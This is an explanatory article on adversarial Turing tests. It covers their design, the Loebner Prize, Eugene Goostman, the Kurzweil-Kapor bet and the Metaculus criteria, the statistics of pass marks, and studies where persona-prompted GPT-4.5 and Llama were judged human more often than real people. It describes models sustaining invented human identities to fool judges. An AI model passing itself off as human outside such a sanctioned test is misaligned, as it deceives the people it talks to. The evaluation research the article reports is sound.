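# Adversarial Turing tests for machine intelligence: design, forecasts and what a pass would show

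## What an adversarial Turing test is

An adversarial Turing test checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation while the people taking part try to expose it. A judge questions unseen candidates and then decides which is the machine. The human candidates, known as foils, try to convince the judge that they are human. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who left open how long the conversation should last, who should judge it and what score should count as a pass. Most later disputes about the test concern these three choices.

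### Turing's game and Turing's prediction

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a more precise one. He began with a parlour game without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y. C questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C get it wrong. If C asks how long his hair is, for example, he might say that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. B tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C should not listen to the man, but this doesn't help her because he can type the same thing.

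A machine then takes A's place, and Turing asks whether C will decide wrongly as often as in the game between the man and the woman. His original standard therefore compares two error rates, but most later tests have dropped this comparison. Later in the paper, he gives B's part to a man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes the game simply as one between a person and a machine, which is how people have generally run it.

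The answers are sent by teleprinter so that voice and appearance don't give the candidate away, but the questions can be on any subject. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the candidate declines, saying it never could write poetry, as well as a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The candidate takes about thirty seconds to add the numbers and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing points out that a man posing as a machine would be exposed by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, so a mistake like this could help a machine pass as a man.

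Turing separately predicted that by about 2000, programmers could make computers play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. This was a forecast of progress, but because it implies that the machine would fool the judge at least 30% of the time, some people have since treated 30% as the test's pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the test from the prediction, treating the time allowed and the success rate as adjustable settings that the prediction fixes at particular values. The test could therefore still be a good one even if the forecast were badly wrong.

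A judge who is right 70% of the time is still telling machines from people much better than chance. In his introduction to a collection of papers on the test, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2004) gives the standard most researchers now use. The judge repeats the test many times, and the machine passes if the judge can do no better than random guessing. A single game proves nothing on this view, because the judge has to pick one of the two candidates even when both are human.

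### One candidate or two

Researchers call Turing's game the three-party test because it has a judge and two candidates, one human and one machine. Different writers call the human candidate the "foil", "confederate" or "witness". In the simpler two-party test, the judge talks to one candidate and says whether it is a person or a machine.

Jones and Bergen (2025) explain in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* why the three-party form is usually harder for the machine. The judge can compare the machine's answers directly with a real person's, whereas a judge with only one candidate has to compare the answers with a mental picture of how people talk, which may be poor. The three-party judge also knows that exactly one candidate is a machine. Two-party judges may not know how many of the candidates they meet are machines, so they can err by calling everyone human or everyone a machine.

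The choice between a two-party and a three-party test affects what a score means. If a credulous judge in a two-party test calls every candidate human, the machine scores 100%, but so do the human foils, so the machine's score is informative only when compared with theirs. In a three-party test, the same judge has to choose between the machine and the human. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Judges who cannot tell the difference will produce a win rate of about 50%, but so will judges who are not paying attention. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a control, because any working test ought to expose such a weak program.

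The advantage of a direct comparison depends on the human foil, who can lose to a very poor program by being rude, bored or odd. In one game that Jones and Bergen reproduce, a judge picked ELIZA over a real person as the human with 87% confidence, explaining that they hoped no real human would be so hostile.

### The Loebner Prize

For decades the best-known attempt to run the test was the Loebner Prize, an annual contest founded by the businessman Hugh Loebner that ran from 1991 to 2019. Shieber served as a referee at the first contest, in Boston's Computer Museum, and became a severe critic of it. Shieber (1994) explains in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the prize committee knew no program of the day could pass an unrestricted test, so it changed the rules to give the programs a chance. Each conversation had to keep to one topic, chosen by the contestant or foil. Judges could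 not use "trickery or guile" and had to respond as they would to any other person. The committee recruited judges with no special expertise in computer science through a newspaper advertisement. Faulty equipment and press deadlines cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

Ten judges talked to six programs and two human foils. Each judge ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people. On average the judges ranked both foils above every program, but five of the ten put the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line. Across all six programs, the judges made eight such mistakes in sixty verdicts. Three judges took one of the foils, a Shakespeare enthusiast named Cynthia Clay, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much about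 Shakespeare.

Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", and Shieber thought the choice both brilliant and fatal to the contest. Whimsical conversation is more a style than a topic, so when the program ignored a question or produced nonsense, the reply passed as whimsy and could not count against it. An earlier program, PARRY, worked in a similar way. It simulated a paranoid patient, and psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling its transcripts from those of real patients. Critics attributed this result to the fact that paranoid patients also wander off the point. After the contest Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program later repeated it, or asking the same question several times. Both methods would have broken the rule against trickery.

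Limiting the topic did not work either. When the referees tried to settle what a judge could ask about Washington, DC, they got stuck on whether a question about marmosets in the city's zoo counted. Turing had chosen conversation because it allows open-ended questioning, and Shieber concluded that the restricted version "rewards cheap tricks". Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy, under the topic "men vs. women".

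Later contests dropped the limits on topic, used some expert judges and allowed more time, and the programs did badly. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) page describes that year's contest, in which four judges, including a professor of artificial intelligence, each tested four programs, each paired with a human. No program fooled any of them. A junior panel of schoolboys with only ten minutes per round also identified the machine every time. The 1991 success therefore seems to have been due more to the rules than to the program. In 2019, the contest's last year, the organisers abandoned the format and let the public chat with programs they knew were programs.

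### The silver medal

Forecasting questions about AI later referred to the Loebner Prize's silver medal. The annual bronze medal went to the best program of the year, regardless of its quality. The silver, worth $25,000, was for a program that could deceive judges in text. The gold, worth $100,000, also required a program to handle sound and images. No program ever won silver or gold.

Loebner (2005), the prize's founder, gives the fullest statement of the silver rule in *Loebner Prize 2006 $2000 and a Bronze Medal*. He planned a final with four judges, four programs and four foils. A judge would spend 27 minutes with each pair, then divide 100 points between the program and the foil according to how human each seemed, with no ties. A program would win a comparison if it got at least 51 points. Each program would meet each judge once, with a different foil each time, and two wins out of four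 would earn the silver medal.

Other accounts differ on how many judges a program had to convince. The International Herald Tribune (2001) said half, which agrees with Loebner's two out of four. IOL, reporting on the 2008 contest, said at least half, in a longer version of the test. But a judge at the 2014 contest wrote in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?* that a program had to convince three of the four judges.

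With only four votes, it matters a lot whether a program needs two or three to earn the medal. If the comparisons are independent, a program that judges cannot tell from a person, and so has a 50% chance of winning each one, would earn the medal in about 69% of contests under the two-vote rule and about 31% under the three-vote rule. A weaker program with a 30% chance of winning each comparison would succeed about 35% of the time under the two-vote rule and about 8% under the three-vote rule. The two-vote rule is therefore lenient, because a program that judges usually catch can still pass by luck. A forecasting question about the silver medal is ambiguous unless it specifies which rule applies.

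### Eugene Goostman

On 8 June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, presented itself as a 13-year-old boy writing in a second language and fooled 33% of the judges. This was above the 30% in Turing's prediction but well below the 50% expected if judges were guessing.

Kevin Warwick, the Reading professor who spoke for the event, stressed that the conversations had been unrestricted. The inventor Ray Kurzweil disagreed, even though he had bet Mitch Kapor $20,000 for charity that a machine would pass by 2029. In *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) argued that the persona was itself a restriction, because judges forgive a foreign child for gaps and misunderstandings that they would not forgive in a fluent adult. He added that five minutes is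 short enough for a program to fool naive judges. When he tried the program himself, he asked how many marbles would be in a bowl if he added two to the two already there. It replied that there were not too many but that it had forgotten the exact number.

Weintraub's program had used the same tactic in 1991, playing a character whose failures looked like part of the role. The rules at Reading did not limit topics, but the program there could limit them through the character it played.

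The trial was also small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers Goostman's 33% alongside Weintraub's five judges out of ten and a 2011 demonstration of another program, Cleverbot, and finds all three trials too small to show how an average judge would do. With five mistakes in ten verdicts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 81%. Goostman had also come eighth out of nine programs when an audience at the University of Exeter voted on their answers to choose the finalists for the 2011 Loebner Prize.

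### Adversarial, informed and long

These cases went wrong in different ways and need different remedies. A test is adversarial if the judges try to unmask the machine and the foils try to prove that they are human. It is informed if the judges and foils know current AI systems and how they tend to fail. It is long if the judges have time to follow up on suspicions, though there is no agreed minimum length.

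A test can have any of these properties without the others. Weintraub knew exactly how to expose his program, but the rules would have stopped him from trying if he had been a judge in 1991, so expertise alone does not make a test adversarial. The schoolboys at Exeter were free to try to expose the machines but had no special training and little time. They succeeded because the programs were weak, and there is no evidence that they would do as well against strong ones.

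Whether a judge counts as informed also depends on when the test is held. Shieber reports an argument by Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford that people had come to easily unmask ELIZA-like programs that would have convinced them 25 years earlier. A judge who knows the weaknesses of one generation of machines may know very little about the next.

The games that Jones and Bergen ran had a five-minute limit and a median of eight messages, which leaves little room to return to an earlier answer. Returning to earlier answers exposed Goostman, which complained that Kurzweil had not said where he lived and made the same complaint twice more after he had told it.

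## The rules and pass marks of the long tests

People who wanted a harder test than five minutes of chat wrote rules that allow two hours. Three sets of rules are especially important because a bet and several long-running forecasts depend on them. One governs Kurzweil's 2002 bet with Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur. The other two govern questions on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The rules differ in who may judge, what the candidates can send and how many judges the machine has to fool.

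### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) agreed in *Bet 1* that the stake would go to the Kurzweil Foundation if a machine passed the test by the end of 2029, and to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if none did. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit, administers the bet. Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* after consulting Kapor.

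A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they send in their place, fill two of the seats and choose the third member. If they can't agree, the foundation appoints someone with a "middle ground" position. The committee then picks three judges and three foils, using its best judgment. Neither group needs any knowledge of AI. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation, which prevents a judge from recognising a foil or asking about a shared memory.

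Judges and foils must also be humans whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, whether through a brain implant or the use of an external computer. In 2002 this rule probably seemed to address a remote possibility. Read literally today, it would bar judges from using a chatbot to check answers and foils from using one to write them.

In each trial, every judge interviews all four candidates, the machine and the three foils, for two hours each. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours for the panel. A session has at least three trials, so it involves at least 72 hours of interviews. Candidates type their answers as in an instant-messaging chat. The rules don't limit the questions, and Kapor wrote in his argument for the bet that questions could draw on anything within human experience, including odd analogies between subjects. Candidates may invent their life stories. The machine needs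 this permission because an honest answer about its childhood would reveal that it is a machine.

After the interviews, each judge labels every candidate human or machine and also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The machine passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank, meaning the middle one of its three ranks, is equal to or higher than the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

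The ranking guards against a credulous judge who calls everyone human. Such a judge helps the machine meet the first condition but still has to put the candidates in order. The labels are needed because suspicious judges may call several candidates machines. A computer could then rank above two foils who were mistaken for machines, even though most of the judges had identified it as one.

The ranking condition is harder to meet for a machine that is good but slightly odd. Suppose all three judges label the machine human but rank it second from bottom, with the same foil below it each time. The machine's median rank is 2, that foil's is 1, and the other two foils' are higher. The machine fails because it has matched or beaten only one foil.

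### Metaculus's long, informed, adversarial test

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), a question written by Matthew Barnett, sets the strictest conditions on the participants. "Long" means that the machine must communicate with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that every judge and every foil must have an expert-level understanding of contemporary AI and of the ways it fails. The adversarial condition is the usual one, but judges and foils must also act in good faith.

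The judges and the human foils therefore all lose if the machine passes, which should make the foils much more useful to the judges than those in earlier contests. A foil who knows what current systems get wrong can choose answers that a machine would struggle to produce. Without that knowledge, a foil may write the same kind of bland paragraph as a chatbot.

Barnett allowed any media as long as the participants can communicate in natural language, and he set no number of judges or foils. He also did not make clear whether each judge must have two hours. Eight judges could arguably satisfy the wording by talking to the machine for 15 minutes each, one after another, but none of them would have much time to follow up a suspicion.

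Metaculus's administrators would have to decide whether such a test was well designed. They can also exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules. The question resolves when someone publishes a credible document reporting a pass, so a company's unpublished internal test would not count.

The machine passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the foils. Any verdict that implies an ordering counts, so the judges don't need to fill in a rating scale. In Barnett's example, there are five foils, and each judge names the candidate most likely to be the machine. The machine passes if at least half of the judges name a foil.

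It would be hard to recruit for one event that counted for both this test and the bet. The bet requires foils whom the judges don't know even by reputation, and Metaculus's question requires experts on both sides, so the organiser would have to find AI experts who had never heard of each other.

### The two-hour test with images and audio

Metaculus's best-known question about AI is when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The system must meet four conditions, one of which is passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, copies the question and its criteria. Participants in the test must be able to send text, images and audio files, as in an ordinary messaging app. The judges are instructed to unmask the machine and to ask interesting and difficult questions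 that favour the human participants.

Allowing images and audio files lets a judge ask for more than text, such as a photograph of the candidate's desk with a spoon balanced on a cup, or a recording of the candidate reading a sentence while walking upstairs. But the clause does not require live voice or video, so the machine would have some time to prepare each file.

The clause sets no pass mark, doesn't specify the number of judges or foils, and doesn't require anyone to be an expert. It requires a system that can "reliably" pass, but a single demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators find the test well designed. A "sufficiently similar" test also counts, which gives the administrators a great deal of discretion. They could accept, for example, a conversation of 110 minutes or one in which the audio failed.

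The other three conditions, which don't involve imitation, require the same system to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, answer questions across many academic fields and solve interview-level programming problems. Metaculus has edited some of this text over time. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% accuracy in every academic subject and 90% on average. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which preserves the Metaculus page as it stood in March 2026, requires only the 90% average. The Turing-test clause is the same in both.

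The question can be settled by a direct demonstration, but it also resolves if the developers of an existing system state confidently and credibly that the system could meet all the conditions, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote that it does. The question could therefore resolve without anyone holding the two-hour test, so a forecast for it is not strictly a forecast of when a machine will take the test and pass.

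| | Kurzweil-Kapor bet | Metaculus: long, informed, adversarial test | Metaculus: test for the first general AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three, chosen by the committee; no expertise required | Any number; all experts on current AI and its failures | Number and expertise not specified |
| Foils | Three, unknown to the judges; no expertise required | Any number; all experts on current AI and its failures | Number and expertise not specified |
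| Questions | Any subject | Any subject; judges do their best to unmask the machine | Interesting and difficult questions that favour humans |
| Channel | Text | Any media that allow natural language | Text, images and audio files |
| Duration | Two hours per interview, 24 hours per trial, at least three trials | At least two consecutive hours | Two hours |
| Pass mark | Two of three judges label the machine human, and its median rank equals or beats that of two of the three foils | At least 50% of judges rate the machine more human than at least 20% of foils | None; one well-designed demonstration is enough |
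| Who decides | The bet's committee | Metaculus's administrators | Metaculus's administrators, with two routes that need no test |

### How hard Metaculus's pass mark is

The 50% in Metaculus's rule resembles the 50% win rate that researchers expect from guessing in a three-party test, and the two are the same when there is a single foil.

With five foils the rule is much more lenient, because the machine only has to seem more human than one of them (20% of five). A judge guessing among six candidates would name the machine about 17% of the time. If the judges named it correctly 50% of the time, they would be three times as accurate as guessing, and a large panel would leave no doubt that they could detect the machine. The machine would still pass, because half of the judges would have named someone else.

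The number of foils the machine has to beat also rises in steps. With one to five foils, it has to beat one. With six, 20% comes to 1.2 people, so it has to beat two, and a judge who names only the likeliest machine no longer gives enough information to decide whether the machine passes. An organiser could therefore make the test easier by choosing five foils or harder by choosing only one.

Then there is luck. Suppose there are five foils and each judge, independently of the others, has a 60% chance of naming the machine. It then has a 40% chance of winning each judge's vote. With three judges it needs two votes, which it can get by winning any two of the three or by winning all of them:

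P(pass) = 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352

So a machine that judges usually catch passes about 35% of the time. For a panel of *n* judges, the general formula adds up the chances of winning *k* votes for every *k* from half the panel (rounded up) to the whole of it:

P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.4^*k* × 0.6^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of *n*. With fifty judges, the machine needs 25 votes but wins 20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. The sum gives it about a 10% chance of reaching 25.

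| Judges | Votes needed | Chance of passing if each judge catches the machine 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 3 | 32% |
| 10 | 5 | 37% |
| 50 | 25 | 10% |
| 100 | 50 | 3% |

Adding a fourth judge to a panel of three helps the machine, because half the votes are enough to pass and two votes are easier to win from four judges than from three. Small panels with an even number of judges are the most lenient under this rule.

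The calculation assumes that the judges err independently, which is unlikely if they all meet the same foils. One foil like the Shakespeare enthusiast at the first Loebner contest could mislead many judges at once, and fifty judges would then give much less protection against a lucky pass than the table implies. Using several groups of foils would help.

### How hard the bet's pass mark is

The bet is stricter than Metaculus's question in one respect, because the machine has to match two of the three foils. To see how much the result still depends on luck, suppose first that the judges can't tell the machine from a person. Each judge then ranks the four candidates in a random order and labels only the bottom one a machine.

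The machine's median rank is then 3 or 4 in half of all trials, and it always passes these because at most one foil can have a higher median. In about 16% of trials its median is 1 and it fails. In the remaining 34% its median is 2, and it passes fewer than one in five of these, when the foils' ranks are spread out in its favour. A machine that nobody could distinguish from a human would therefore pass a single trial of the bet with probability 36/64, or about 56%, and fail about 44% of the time.

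Conversely, a weaker machine can pass by luck. If each judge ranks the machine last 60% of the time and otherwise ranks it first, second or third at random, it passes a trial about 21% of the time. Under Metaculus's rule, with three judges and three foils, the same machine would have a 35% chance of passing.

A session has at least three trials, and Kurzweil's text leaves out how their results combine. It refers simply to a computer that passes "as described above". The committee could accept one successful trial, require a majority or require all of them, and the choice would have a large effect:

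| Rule for combining three trials | Perfect imitator | Machine that each judge catches 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at least one | 92% | 50% |
| Pass at least two | 59% | 11% |
| Pass all three | 18% | 1% |

If a single pass were enough, Kurzweil would win about half the time with a machine that judges usually catch. If the committee required three passes out of three, Kapor would probably win even against a perfect imitator. A majority rule is the most sensible, but nine verdicts are still too few to distinguish well between these two machines. Kurzweil and Kapor may change the rules if they find them inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent, and the committee writes the detailed procedures for each session. They would do well to settle how many passes are required before anyone knows the results.

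### Why a win rate near 50% can mislead

Researchers who run shorter tests usually have more games and report a win rate instead of a panel's vote. They then test whether the rate differs significantly from 50%. If the judges were guessing, the win rate over *n* games would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 50/√*n* percentage points. A result is significant at the usual 5% level when it is at least about two standard deviations from 50%.

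Testing for a significant difference from chance is a reasonable way to show that judges can detect a machine, but a poor way to show that they can't, because a small study will rarely find a significant difference whether or not there is one. With 36 games, the standard deviation of the win rate is about 8 percentage points, so any win rate from roughly 34% to 66% would not differ significantly from chance.

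In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe a three-party test in Finnish in which 36 judges each questioned a hidden person and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. They preregistered the prediction that the judges would beat chance, and they counted the model as passing if the judges' final verdicts did not differ significantly from chance. Seventeen judges were right, sixteen were wrong and three were undecided. Counting a right verdict as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an undecided one as 0, the average was 0.03. This did not differ significantly from zero (p = 0.865), so the model passed.

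The average is very close to chance, but very uncertain. The reported standard deviation implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.30 to 0.36, which corresponds to judges being right between 35% and 68% of the time. If the judges' true accuracy were 60%, a test with 36 games would detect that they did better than chance only about one time in five.

The average score can also be near zero when judges detect differences but misread them. The Finnish judges gave a verdict and a reason after each of 178 exchanges. When they relied on language, such as slang or a missing comma, they were wrong much more often than right, with an average score of −0.35. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, but the model wrote it well. When they relied on what they knew about the limits of language models, they averaged 0.29, though on only 24 exchanges, and these successes were partly cancelled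 by their errors. A panel that had learned to ignore slang might have done considerably better against the same model, which is one reason Metaculus's requirement for informed judges could change the result.

### How many games a test needs

The standard remedy is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then play enough games to detect it. The chance of detecting a real difference is called the test's power, and researchers often aim for 80%. If judges are truly right a fraction *p* of the time, the number of games needed is approximately

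*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a true accuracy of 60%, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.84 × 0.49, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194 games.

| True accuracy of the judges | Games needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 56% | 543 |
| 55% | 783 |

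Halving the difference from 50% roughly quadruples the number of games required. The same figures apply when the machine's win rate is above 50%. Rao (2026) reports in *AI has passed the Turing test* that one model's win rate of 56% was "statistically indistinguishable" from chance. A study would need more than 500 games with that model to be likely to distinguish a true rate of 56% from chance, so readers can learn little from the phrase unless they know how many games the researchers played.

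An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers choose a margin in advance, such as 10 percentage points either side of 50%, and conclude that the judges are close to guessing only if the whole 90% confidence interval falls within it. A small study now makes it harder for the machine to pass, because the interval is wider. With 36 games, the interval extends about 14 points in each direction, so no result could meet a 10-point margin. If the judges really were guessing, the researchers would need about 215 games to have an 80% chance of confirming it with a 10-point margin, and nearly 860 with a 5-point margin.

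A machine whose win rate is far above 50% would also fail this test. Whether it should fail depends on the test's purpose. Judges who pick the machine 70% of the time can tell the candidates apart, but they mistake the machine for the human. If the aim is to test whether the machine can convince people that it is human, it has clearly succeeded, and researchers can use a one-sided version that only rules out a win rate well below 50%. If the aim is to test whether the machine's conversation differs from a person's, the judges have found a difference and may learn to use it to identify the machine.

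### Careless judges and control systems

More games do not help if the judges are not trying. Suppose attentive judges correctly identify a machine 70% of the time, but half the judges click at random. The measured accuracy falls to 60%, halfway between 70% and 50%, and the number of games needed to detect the machine rises from 47 to 194. If all judges click at random, the machine will pass even a large equivalence test.

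A control system can show whether judges are paying attention. According to Rao, judges in Jones and Bergen's study picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of games and OpenAI's GPT-4o, also a control, in 21%. Judges who guessed blindly would have picked ELIZA half the time, so at most 46% of the judges can have been doing so. The true share is probably lower, since at least one judge had a reason, however bad, for preferring ELIZA. The control therefore rules out the possibility that nobody was paying attention.

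Spotting ELIZA does not show that the judges were skilled, because it takes little more than reading the program's replies. A judge who can do so may still miss every subtle sign of a modern language model. A better check on expert judges would include a stronger control, such as a model a year or two old that people with the right knowledge ought to catch. If the experts caught the older model and missed the newer one, their failure would be much stronger evidence that the newer one can pass as human.

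Segersven and Henttonen describe no control system in their Finnish test. Their judges wrote reasons for their verdicts, which is some evidence that they were paying attention but doesn't show how often they would have caught a weaker program. The rules of the long tests don't require a control system. The bet allows only one computer per trial, so adding a control would mean changing the rules or running extra trials. The Metaculus administrators could treat the lack of a control as a design flaw, but they don't have to.

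Long interviews make large samples hard to collect. A three-party test with 194 two-hour games would take 388 hours of judging and as many hours from the foils. In the bet's format, where each verdict on the machine comes after eight hours of interviews, 194 verdicts would take 1,552 hours of judging. This would be expensive if the judges and foils all had to be AI experts. A long test is therefore likely to be small, and a single narrow pass should not convince anyone who doubted the machine beforehand. A long test would give much better evidence if the organisers repeated it with new judges and foils and published the full transcripts, so that others could see what the judges had tried.

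### Whether anyone has held such a test

As of October 2026, there was no known report of a test that met any of the three sets of rules. Someone may have run one privately, but a private test would not resolve Metaculus's question about the long, informed, adversarial test. That question was still unresolved in October 2025, and Metaculus's question on the first general AI system was still open in March 2026.

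The published tests fall short in several ways. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that models passed Jones and Bergen's tests in conversations of five or 15 minutes. The Finnish games had no time limit and came closer on length, at 30 to 100 minutes, but this included the time participants spent answering someone else's questions, because everyone played judge and foil at once. The researchers drew the participants from a university's database of volunteers and did not select them for expertise in AI.

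The Kurzweil-Kapor bet is also undecided. Barnett's separate Metaculus question on it, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), was still open in October 2025 and closes at the end of 2029. Kurzweil has not claimed victory based on other people's tests. After the Eugene Goostman announcement, *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) noted that Goostman had not passed the bet's version and that Kurzweil expected many dubious claims before a real pass. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google* still gave 2029 as his predicted date for a pass, although he thought the forecast might prove conservative.

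Kurzweil, another committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call a session before 2029 and supply the computer, but a committee member who does so has to provide or raise the money. The foundation can refuse to run more than two early sessions if it finds further ones too burdensome. Under the rules, a final session is expected in 2029. If no machine has passed by the end of that year, Kapor wins, even if nobody entered a suitable machine.

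The creator of the Manifold prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* thinks that only a test arranged by the Long Now Foundation can decide the bet. Kurzweil's rules support this reading, since they define a pass in terms of their own committee and procedure. Even if a laboratory published a flawless two-hour test, the bet would remain open unless Kapor conceded.

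In the comments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on when a machine will be capable of passing a high-quality Turing test, one trader doubted that anyone was planning an actual test and thought such questions would most likely be resolved by a concession. Another argued that no company would ever train an AI to lie as much as the bet requires, which would leave Kapor the winner by the letter of the rules. The results of the short tests weaken that argument. Jones told UC San Diego that it was relatively easy to prompt existing models to be indistinguishable from humans, and those models had no special training in deception. No published test has examined whether a prompt would be enough to sustain an invented life for two hours against three judges who each have all day.

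## Short text tests that language models have passed

Since 2023 researchers have given language models several short text tests, and in some the judges could not identify the machine. The strongest evidence comes from the three-party test in Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the journal version of their 2025 preprint. The models passed after both five and fifteen minutes, but they did so reliably only when the researchers told them what kind of person to imitate.

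### The two-party tests that came first

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs turned the test into an online game, which more than 1.5 million people played in its first month. As Jannai, Meron and colleagues explain in *Human or Not?* (2023), each player chatted with a partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. Players had 20 seconds to write a message of up to 100 characters, so a typical chat had four or five messages from each side. The bots ran on several language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and each played an invented character with a name, a job and a home town. The developers gave them local news and weather, slowed their replies to imitate typing and made some of them leave the chat when a player was offensive.

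Players guessed correctly in 60% of games against bots and 73% of games against people. They were poor judges, but they could still tell the two apart, because they took bots for people only 40% of the time. The bots did fulfil Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, although the games lasted only two minutes instead of five.

Players caught the bots about as often as usual in the roughly 650,000 chats that touched on personal relationships and in another 400,000 on opinions and preferences. In 26,000 chats where someone commented on spelling, players caught the bots only 55% of the time, probably because they took mistakes as a sign of a human and the developers had told the bots to make some. Players who asked about geopolitical conflicts caught the bots 68% of the time, perhaps because they lacked up-to-date information.

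The game was only loosely adversarial. Many players pretended to be bots for fun, which must have lowered the 73%, and nobody gained anything by convincing a partner that they were human.

For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Jones and Bergen recruited 500 people online and split them into five groups. One group served as foils, with instructions to persuade the judges that they were human. The others were judges, who each spent five minutes questioning a foil, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Everyone played once. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of its games, and Jones and Bergen report 77% for its successor, GPT-4o, in the same kind of test.

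These scores did not show whether the models would pass in a direct comparison with a person. Early three-party tests suggested that they would not, because judges identified the older language models used in those tests as the machine more than 90% of the time.

### How the three-party test worked

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego, who took part for course credit. They then repeated the experiment with 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as foil, in random order.

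The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and sent the first message in each. Nobody could send two messages in a row, and no message could exceed 300 characters. After at most five minutes, the judge chose which one they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of 4.2 minutes.

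The main models tested were GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1, from Meta. The controls were ELIZA and GPT-4o with minimal instructions. Each judge met one control, one of the main models with minimal instructions, and both main models with a persona prompt. Instant replies would have revealed that a model was a machine, so the researchers delayed each reply according to its length and the length of the judge's message.

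| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with online participants | Overall | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

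Judges chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person in nearly three out of four games. Student judges could ask about local lunch spots or campus slang, an advantage the online judges lacked, but they still chose the machine over a fellow student 69% of the time.

Llama's 56% is harder to interpret because it averages two different results. Online judges chose Llama over the person significantly more often than chance, while students chose it slightly less often than chance. If the two groups had been equally good at spotting the model, a gap this large would appear in only about one study in 400.

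The student result is also the weakest of the passes. It rests on 108 games, and the 95% confidence interval for Llama's win rate runs from about 36% to 55%, so the students' true accuracy could have been as high as 64%. Jones and Bergen counted it as a pass because the win rate was not significantly below 50%. Llama would not have passed with the students if the test had required ruling out any win rate below 40%, a fairly mild demand. GPT-4.5 would easily have met this requirement with both groups.

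Turing's own forecast, that average judges would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning, is a much lower bar. Even when the models had minimal prompts, judges were right in about 64% of five-minute games against GPT-4.5 and 62% against Llama. Against the two controls, they were right more than 70% of the time.

### The persona prompt

The minimal prompt told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge it was human. It also included the instructions given to the human players, a description of the chat window and some news from after the model's training. The version for students added the current psychology courses, and the online version added the payment for taking part, since any real participant would know these things.

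The persona prompt added an instruction to answer as a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and the two main models after trying five prompts and seven language models in an exploratory study. The 73% is therefore the score of a hand-picked combination. Choosing it this way is fair for testing whether any machine can pass, but the score is weak evidence of how a typical chatbot would do.

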